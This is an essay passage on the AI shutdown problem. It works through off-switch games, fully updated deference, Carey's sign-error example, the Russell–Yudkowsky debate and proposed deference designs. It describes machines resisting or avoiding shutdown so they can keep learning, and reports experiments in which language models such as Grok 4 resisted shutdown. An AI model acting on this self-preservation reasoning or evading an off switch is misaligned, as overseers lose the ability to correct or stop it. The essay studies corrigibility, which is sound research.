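Garber and colleagues argue that bypassing the human matters even though the machine does it only when it expects her to benefit. The payoff in the model may not capture everything she cares about, and a machine that maximizes an incomplete version of her preferences could bypass her when she would have wanted to stop it.

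Designers who want a machine to defer regardless could make deference a goal in its own right. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi proposes a machine with five separate utility terms, including one for deference and one for its task, weighted so that no gain on the task can outweigh a loss of deference. Nayebi proves that this works in a single round of the partially observable off-switch game. However, Harriet may do worse with such a machine. In the first file-deletion game, a machine that always asked would leave her 3/4 worse off on average than one that ran old-style code immediately, unless it could also tell her what kind of code it had.

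## What happens once the machine has learned what it can?

A machine that defers only because it is unsure what Harriet wants will stop deferring once it is sure enough. It can become surer by watching her, questioning her or reading her old letters, and a more capable machine will learn faster. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the group that worked on indifference to shutdown in 2015, calls this the problem of *fully updated deference*. The online encyclopedia Arbital gives the full argument in its entry *Problem of fully updated deference*. A machine that has learned all it can about its objective has no further reason to defer, and it may resist shutdown well before then so that it can finish learning.

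The off-switch paper contains most of the premises. The machine's incentive to defer falls to zero as its uncertainty about the human's preferences disappears, and a machine certain of those preferences should wait for her only if she is perfectly rational. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that if such a machine expects her to choose badly, it should try to prevent this, and they warn designers that an overconfident machine will be hard to correct. They also foresaw that a machine might disable its switch, learn from other sources and then decide. But their game lasts one round, and they left longer games and mistaken models to later work.

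### Two favourable observations

A small example shows how quickly deference can end. Suppose a plan is worth 1 to Harriet if it is good for her and −L if it is bad. The machine thinks it is good with probability p, and Harriet rules wrongly with probability ε in either case. Then

Act = p − (1 − p)L,

Defer = p(1 − ε) − (1 − p)εL.

Deferring beats acting if the harm she would prevent, (1 − p)(1 − ε)L, is greater than the benefit she would block, pε. In terms of the odds that the plan is good, this means

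p/(1 − p) < L(1 − ε)/ε.

If a bad plan would leave her 10 worse off and she errs 5 per cent of the time, the limit is 10 × 0.95/0.05 = 190. The machine should act without her once it is more than about 99.5 per cent sure.

Suppose the machine starts at even odds and collects independent observations, each right 95 per cent of the time, perhaps by checking how she reacted to similar plans. By Bayes' rule, each favourable observation multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.05 = 19.

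| Favourable observations | Odds that the plan is good | Acting | Deferring | Listening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −4.5 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 19 | 0.45 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 361 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 6,859 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

The first observation strengthens the incentive to defer. It raises the advantage of deferring over the next best choice from 0.23 to 0.43, and changes that next best choice from dropping the plan to acting. The second observation ends the incentive to defer. If Harriet refused then, the odds would fall only from 361:1 to 19:1, and the plan would still be worth 0.45 on average, so the machine would have an incentive to overrule her.

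Higher stakes shift the range of odds in which the machine defers, but crossing that range takes no more observations than before. The machine should drop the plan without asking if the odds are below Lε/(1 − ε), which is about 0.53 here, so it defers while the odds are between 0.53 and 190. If her loss from a bad plan were 1,000 instead of 10, both limits would be a hundred times higher. The machine would then need more evidence before proposing the plan at all, but the upper limit would still be 361 times the lower one, and two observations would still multiply the odds by 361. Only a more reliable human increases the ratio between the limits. If she errs one time in a thousand, the upper limit is about a million times the lower one, and crossing the range takes about five observations. If she never errs, there is no upper limit, although the gain from asking soon becomes so small that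 even the slightest drawback to asking outweighs it.

Whether Harriet is worse off when the machine stops asking depends on whether its probabilities are right. If they are, she gains about 0.02 on average when it acts without asking after two favourable observations. But suppose the second observation just repeats the first, as when one hotel review copies another, and the machine counts them as independent. The true odds are then 19, and acting without her leaves her 0.43 worse off on average than asking. The machine makes the same calculation with the same confidence in both cases.

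### Staying on in order to learn

In the off-switch game, a machine that accepts shutdown gives up a single plan. A machine that expects to keep working also gives up whatever it could have done with what it would have learned if it hadn't accepted shutdown. Arbital describes a machine that thinks one of three utility functions is correct. The argument is easier to follow with holidays as the example.

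Suppose the machine thinks Harriet wants to go to the beach, the mountains or a city, each with equal probability. It starts to book a beach holiday, and she reaches for the off switch. The machine infers that she doesn't want the beach, which leaves the mountains and the city equally likely. The right holiday is worth 100 to her and the wrong one is worth nothing. If she switches the machine off and arranges the trip herself, she will do it less well, and the holiday will be worth 60. Guessing between the mountains and the city is worth 50 on average, so the machine should let her switch it off.

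So far, this supports Russell. If ten possibilities were left, guessing would be worth only 10, and the machine should accept shutdown even if Harriet could get only 11 by herself. She can be much less competent than the machine and still be worth deferring to, because she knows what she wants.

Arbital adds another option. The machine can prevent the shutdown, find out which holiday she wants and book it, which is worth 100. This option beats shutdown as long as the machine estimates that it has more than a 60 per cent chance of identifying the right holiday. The machine has an incentive to prevent the shutdown as soon as it foresees that it can learn, while it is still uncertain what she wants.

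Arbital goes further and argues that a sufficiently capable machine will behave as if it had already finished updating. This is right if the machine can predict its conclusion, since a Bayesian who knows what they will believe tomorrow should believe it today. But a machine that can't yet tell whether Harriet prefers mountains or cities can't act as if it knew. It can predict only that it will eventually stop needing her. That gives it a reason to stay switched on, but not to be reckless in the meantime.

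According to Arbital, designers couldn't prevent this by making the machine believe that it can't learn what people want by watching them, because deference depends on the machine believing that it can. Harriet's reaching for the switch is informative only if her behaviour reflects what she wants, and then the machine can learn from the rest of her behaviour too. If no evidence could ever settle what people want, the machine would average over the possibilities and pursue the average as a fixed objective. This argument leaves out the case in which only Harriet's ruling on a particular plan is informative, so the machine has to consult her about every new plan. But it could then disable the switch and ask for her advice, which is worth at least as much to it as her veto.

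In the holiday example, a rational Harriet who understood the machine would leave it on, because she would get 100 that way and only 60 by turning it off. If she presses the switch anyway, either she is making a mistake or the machine is wrong about what it has to offer her.

### An error that learning does not correct

The machine can't reach the second conclusion if its model excludes it. Carey (2017) gives examples of this in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, where the human gives orders and the machine decides whether to obey. A risky action has a reward of 2 if a parameter θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1, while a safe action always has a reward of 1. The two values of θ are equally likely, and only the human knows which is correct. In nine cases out of ten, the builders have programmed the risky action's reward correctly, as 2 − 52θ. In the tenth, they have made a sign error, and the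 machine uses 2 + 52θ.

The faulty machine always takes the risky action, because it calculates that this will pay either 2 or 54. Although it is uncertain about θ and may even learn the right value from the human's orders, no belief about θ would make the safe action look better. Similarly, a machine that thinks a hotel is worth between 10 and 90 to Harriet is very unsure of her preferences but sees no chance that she should refuse. The sign error coincides with θ = 1 in 5 per cent of cases, and the loss of 50 in each lowers the average payoff by 2.5. Nothing in the game actually pays more than 2, so the human loses on average whatever she does.

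Carey then adds a shutdown order and tries several ways of making it work.

| How the machine treats shutdown | What the faulty machine does | What the human can get on average |
|---|---|---|
| It decides for itself whether to obey | Ignores the order | A loss |
| Its builders have hard-coded it to obey | Shuts down | At least 0.9 |
| Hard-coded, but it can avoid the situation in which the order works | Avoids that situation | A loss |
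| As above, with a large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, but so does a working machine | 0 |
| As above, with a reward equal to what it expected from staying on, if avoidance has a small cost | Shuts down | At least 0.9 |
| The same reward, if avoidance brings a small benefit | Avoids that situation | A loss |

The 0.9 comes from a cautious strategy in which the human orders the safe action and, if the machine takes the risky one anyway, orders it to shut down. The payoff is 1 if the machine works and 0 if it is faulty. The last two rows show that the indifference approach can be fragile, at least in this simple form, because a trivial change in the cost of avoiding the switch determines whether the switch protects her.

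Carey says that an incorrect prior could cause the same problem as the sign error. The theorems on obedience and deference assume that the machine's beliefs about θ are correct given the evidence. If the machine has the wrong prior or the wrong payoff function, more evidence may not bring its beliefs closer to the truth.

Testing the model before trusting it doesn't solve this completely. Milli and colleagues proposed that a robot obey for a while and check how well it could have predicted its orders, but this test fails if the robot can't tell two actions apart. Carey imagines a robot that treats a better action and a worse one as the same action. It sees the human choose that action every time, concludes that its predictions are perfect, and from then on always performs the worse version. If the better action was shutting down, the robot will ignore shutdown orders permanently.

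A commenter on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* agrees that misspecification is a real problem, but replies that any method can fail if implemented wrongly. This is true, but some methods in the table fail more easily than others. Despite the sign error, the hard-coded switch worked as long as the machine couldn't avoid it, whereas the machine that learned what people want and made its own decision did not respond to the order. Carey therefore wants a small shutdown module, simple enough for builders to verify, that can override the machine even if they have made serious mistakes elsewhere. The machine should have no incentive to remove the module and a slight incentive to keep it. Carey thinks such a machine could probably be described within an assistance game, but doesn't describe one.

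### Can the machine be wrong beyond correction?

The two sides debated this directly in Scott Alexander's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022), which published their replies. (CHAI is Russell's research centre at Berkeley.) Alexander illustrates Yudkowsky's argument with a machine that believes people want the universe filled with paperclips but doesn't know which colour they prefer. The people point out that if it lets them switch it off, they will at least produce plenty of things in the right colour. The machine asks for their favourite colour, and once they tell it, it kills them and starts making paperclips in that colour.

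Russell objected that a machine could have such beliefs only if its builders gave zero probability to every objective that did not involve paperclips. He said the machine should start with a weak prior and gradually converge, acting cautiously and asking permission along the way, and should never become absolutely certain of something false. If it is rightly certain what the human would decide, it is indifferent between asking and acting, and Russell sees nothing wrong with that.

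Yudkowsky answered that a machine will stop learning, even if it is still uncertain, once it expects that no further evidence will be worth collecting. It then maximizes the average of the remaining possibilities, and he expects that, with any learning rule people currently know how to state, this average will be far from what they value. Alexander concludes that the crux is whether the machine can end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody can correct.

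In the holiday example, suppose the machine gives probability q to its list of holidays being badly wrong and Harriet being much worse off if it continues. If so, she would certainly press the switch. If the list is right, she would press it only by mistake, 5 per cent of the time, and continuing is worth 40 more to her than shutting down.

| Prior probability q that the list is badly wrong | After one press | After two independent presses | Harm that would make it accept shutdown after one press |
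|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17% | 80% | More than about 200 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 29% | More than about 2,000 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | No amount |

A machine that gives the truth even a small probability will respond to a human who keeps pressing, but if that probability is tiny, the machine may also need to recognize that the harm could be large. If it gives the truth zero probability, it will treat every press as a mistake, however many there are. Russell's description fits the first two rows and Yudkowsky's fits the last.

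Defenders of assistance games can argue that fully updated deference isn't a separate problem. If the machine's prior includes the truth and its reasoning is sound, it resists shutdown only when it has good evidence that shutdown would be bad for people. If its prior excludes the truth, the problem is the prior, and that flaw would damage almost any approach. One can easily describe a prior that excludes nothing, such as one that gives some weight to every objective a computer program could represent, but reasoning with it could take an impossible amount of computation. Developers may also be under more pressure to make machines effective than to keep the machines' beliefs accurate.

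I think this is a fair account of where the error lies, but it doesn't restore the safeguard. People want an off switch mainly in case they have made a mistake building the machine. A machine that defers out of uncertainty will respect the switch after some mistakes, but not after one that makes it confidently wrong. Builders who rely on its uncertainty therefore still have to specify a learning rule that eventually gives the right answer. Arbital adds that a machine would resist changes to its learning rule just as a machine with a fixed objective would resist changes to that objective.

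Russell also replies that a learning rule can be slightly wrong and still do a lot of good. If the machine's final objective gives people 99.9 per cent of what the right one would have given them, they are probably much better off than without its help. Yudkowsky doesn't dispute the arithmetic but doubts that the error would be so small. An objective can match Harriet's on almost every hotel she has ever stayed in and still favour something terrible among the options she has never seen. Russell and Yudkowsky agree that a rule for learning values should be simpler to write down than the values themselves. Russell compares writing such a rule to writing an algorithm for square roots instead of guessing the square root of a huge number. Yudkowsky accepts that this is progress towards a machine nobody would need to switch off, but not towards one that people could switch off if the rule were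 wrong.

### How likely is such an error?

None of these examples shows how often a machine would be so badly mistaken. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that the case for expecting such mistakes is weaker than many researchers suppose. The paper concludes that the leading arguments need substantial extra assumptions to show that a machine about to cause a catastrophe would be hard to shut down.

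Thorstad gives the example of a dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk. The dog would rather eat it than not, but once its owner asks, it prefers to drop it and does. A machine might likewise prefer to keep running and still shut down on request, either because it cares about respecting people's wishes or because it takes the request as a sign that something terrible may happen. Thorstad credits the second reason to the work on assistance games. To show that the machine would refuse, a pessimist has to assume that it will be badly confused about human preferences, or largely unconcerned with them, even when people state them emphatically.

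Fully updated deference describes one way a machine could become this confused, and Carey's sign error is a concrete case. But Carey chose the 10 per cent chance of an error for illustration, and Arbital's claim that every known learning rule would end up far from human values is an unproved judgement. Thorstad's optimism also has a condition, because the request raises a machine's estimate of the probability of catastrophe only if that estimate started above zero, as in the first two rows of the table above.

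Experiments on language models don't settle the question. Thorstad discusses a study in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues told thirteen models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, that they would be shut down partway through a set of mathematics problems. Three of them resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. When told to allow the shutdown, two of the three resisted between 0 and 2 per cent of the time, but Grok 4 still resisted 72 per cent of the time. A team at DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply. Nothing serious was at stake in these tests, and they don't show whether a model resisted because it had become confident about what people wanted.

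### An old reason to stop asking

The first half of the objection is a direct application of the classical theorem. A machine that would carry out its plan whatever Harriet said gains nothing from hearing her answer, like the photographer with the 65 per cent forecast. Chajewska and colleagues' program stopped questioning patients at the same point Yudkowsky describes, when more evidence was no longer worth gathering. That program was supposed to stop, because its purpose was to make a recommendation, not to remain under the patient's control.

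By the same theorem, the value of information can give a machine a reason to resist being switched off by Harriet as well as a reason to consult her. In the holiday example, learning whether she prefers the mountains or the city raises the expected result from 50 to 100. The machine gains that 50 only if it is still running when the information arrives, just as a forecast helps the photographer only if it comes before the last train.

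However, the theorem can't explain why a confident machine would do worse by deferring, because that loss comes from handing over the decision. It also can't show whether the machine's confidence is justified, because it takes the machine's probabilities as given.

A machine that had learned Harriet's tastes perfectly would still have a reason to ask her about facts that only she knew, such as the building work under the hotel's windows, until it could discover such facts more reliably by itself.

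### A doubt that evidence cannot remove

A machine might keep deferring if it never became sure enough to stop. In the example with L = 10 and a 5 per cent error rate, it defers as long as it believes there is at least a 1 in 191 chance that the plan is bad. Suppose its builders make it believe there is a 1 per cent chance that its whole picture of Harriet is wrong in a way that nothing it can observe by itself would reveal. Evidence can't distinguish between two hypotheses that predict the same evidence, so the doubt remains and the machine keeps deferring however much it learns.

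Harriet's rulings are also evidence about whether the machine's picture is right. If it is right, she approves the machine's plan 95 per cent of the time. If it is wrong, she approves the plan only by mistake, 5 per cent of the time. A single approval reduces the odds that the picture is wrong from 1 to 99 to 1 to 1,881. If the same fault would make all the machine's plans bad, it no longer has a reason to defer to her about the next plan.

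Arbital raises this problem in general terms, asking why a machine that had taken account of people's warnings would still expect its own reasoning to be bad. To keep deferring, it would have to believe that it will reach the wrong answer even after allowing for that belief. Arbital compares this to the Death in Damascus puzzle, in which Death, an excellent predictor, tells a traveller that he will die in whichever of two cities he chooses. Some decision theories can represent the traveller's problem, but Arbital offers the comparison only as a possible direction for research.

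### Deference as a goal

Other researchers have designed machines whose willingness to be shut down doesn't depend on uncertainty about the objective. The philosopher Elliott Thornley starts from a theorem that Thorstad explains in detail. A machine can leave its shutdown button alone, prevent people from pressing it or press it itself. Thornley assumes, among other things, that the machine's preferences are transitive and that it cares only about outcomes, not about whether it has interfered with the button. Under these assumptions, the machine will try to prevent people from pressing the button if it prefers what will happen when the button isn't pressed, and will try to press the button itself if it prefers what will happen when it is.

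Thornley responds by giving the machine *incomplete preferences*. It has ordinary preferences between futures of the same length but none between futures of different lengths. This differs from regarding them as equally good, because a machine that did so would prefer whichever one was slightly improved. Thornley's machine would still have no preference between them.

Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues trained machines to behave like this in small grid worlds, where they collected coins and could press a button to postpone shutdown. The training rewarded machines for choosing at random how long they would run, and for collecting as many coins as possible in that time. The machines scored close to the maximum on both.

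Thorstad objects that this imposes a high "safety tax", meaning a loss of performance in exchange for safety. Suppose a short game offers 1 coin and a longer one offers 99. A machine that wants only coins always chooses the longer game, but one that chooses between the two lengths at random collects 50 on average. The loss has no upper limit, because the odds of choosing each game stay the same however many coins the longer one offers. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness differs from the ordinary one.

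Nayebi gives deference so much weight that no gain on the machine's other goals can make up for failing to wait. The machine scores +1 for proposing its plan and waiting, and −1 for acting alone or switching itself off. Its other goals, in descending order of priority, are keeping the switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task.

The score for waiting doesn't depend on what the machine believes about the plan, so learning can't reduce it. After two favourable observations, acting alone was worth about 0.02 more to Harriet than deferring. If the weight on deference is 100, the machine scores 200 more for waiting than for acting, so it will wait after any number of observations.

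A drawback of this is that the machine must also propose plans it thinks are bad, because switching itself off counts as a failure to defer. After one *unfavourable* observation, the plan has a 95 per cent chance of being bad. An ordinary machine would drop it, and Harriet would get 0. Nayebi's machine proposes it and waits, and if she still errs 5 per cent of the time, she loses 0.43 on average. In practice the machine could warn her, since it has to tell the truth, and a warning might make her less likely to err.

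Nayebi proves that a machine can be corrigible without being beneficial, and vice versa. To show that this design doesn't leave people worse off on average, Nayebi assumes that doing nothing is safe and that the human always stops a plan that looks worse to her than doing nothing. Nayebi also shows that if the errors in learning the five goals and in planning are small, the chance of a failure in a single round is small too. This partly answers Carey's concern, but only if the builders' mistakes are small, and a reversed sign on the most important goal would be a large mistake.

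Benavoli and colleagues rank only two things, obeying a shutdown instruction and doing the task. A bonus for obedience would have to be larger than anything the machine could gain by disobeying. Suppose each remaining task is worth 10 and obeying is worth 25. The machine will shut down if it has one or two tasks left, but not if it has three, because finishing them is worth 30. An infinite bonus would fix this but make the machine useless, because a good way of doing its task and a bad one would have the same infinite value when both came with the bonus.

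They therefore use a *lexicographic* ranking, which works like alphabetical order. The machine first compares its options by whether they comply with the instruction, and considers the task only to break ties. If people tell it to keep running, the same rule stops it from shutting itself down. Benavoli and colleagues recommend building this ranking in rather than relying on a machine to learn it from examples of human choices. If the examples don't record whether the person wanted a shutdown, the machine will learn that shutdown is always better or always worse, depending on which choice was more common in the examples.

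They warn that absolute priorities are harder to apply to vaguer rules. A machine that put "do not kill" above everything else might refuse to drive, because every journey carries some risk of a fatal accident. An instruction to shut down is clearer, but people still need to ensure that stopping is safe, for example by having a pilot ready to take over when an autopilot switches off. Benavoli and colleagues leave open how to implement the ranking. *The Veto Variable* describes a different route, suggested by Paul Christiano, in which training rewards deference and penalizes avoiding shutdown until the disposition to defer becomes stable.

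Uncertainty still matters in Benavoli and colleagues' design, but only in the lower level of the ranking. A machine that is unsure which hotel Harriet would like has the usual reason to ask her, and it may stop asking once it has learned her tastes. If she then tells it to shut down, it will do so even if it is certain she is making a mistake.
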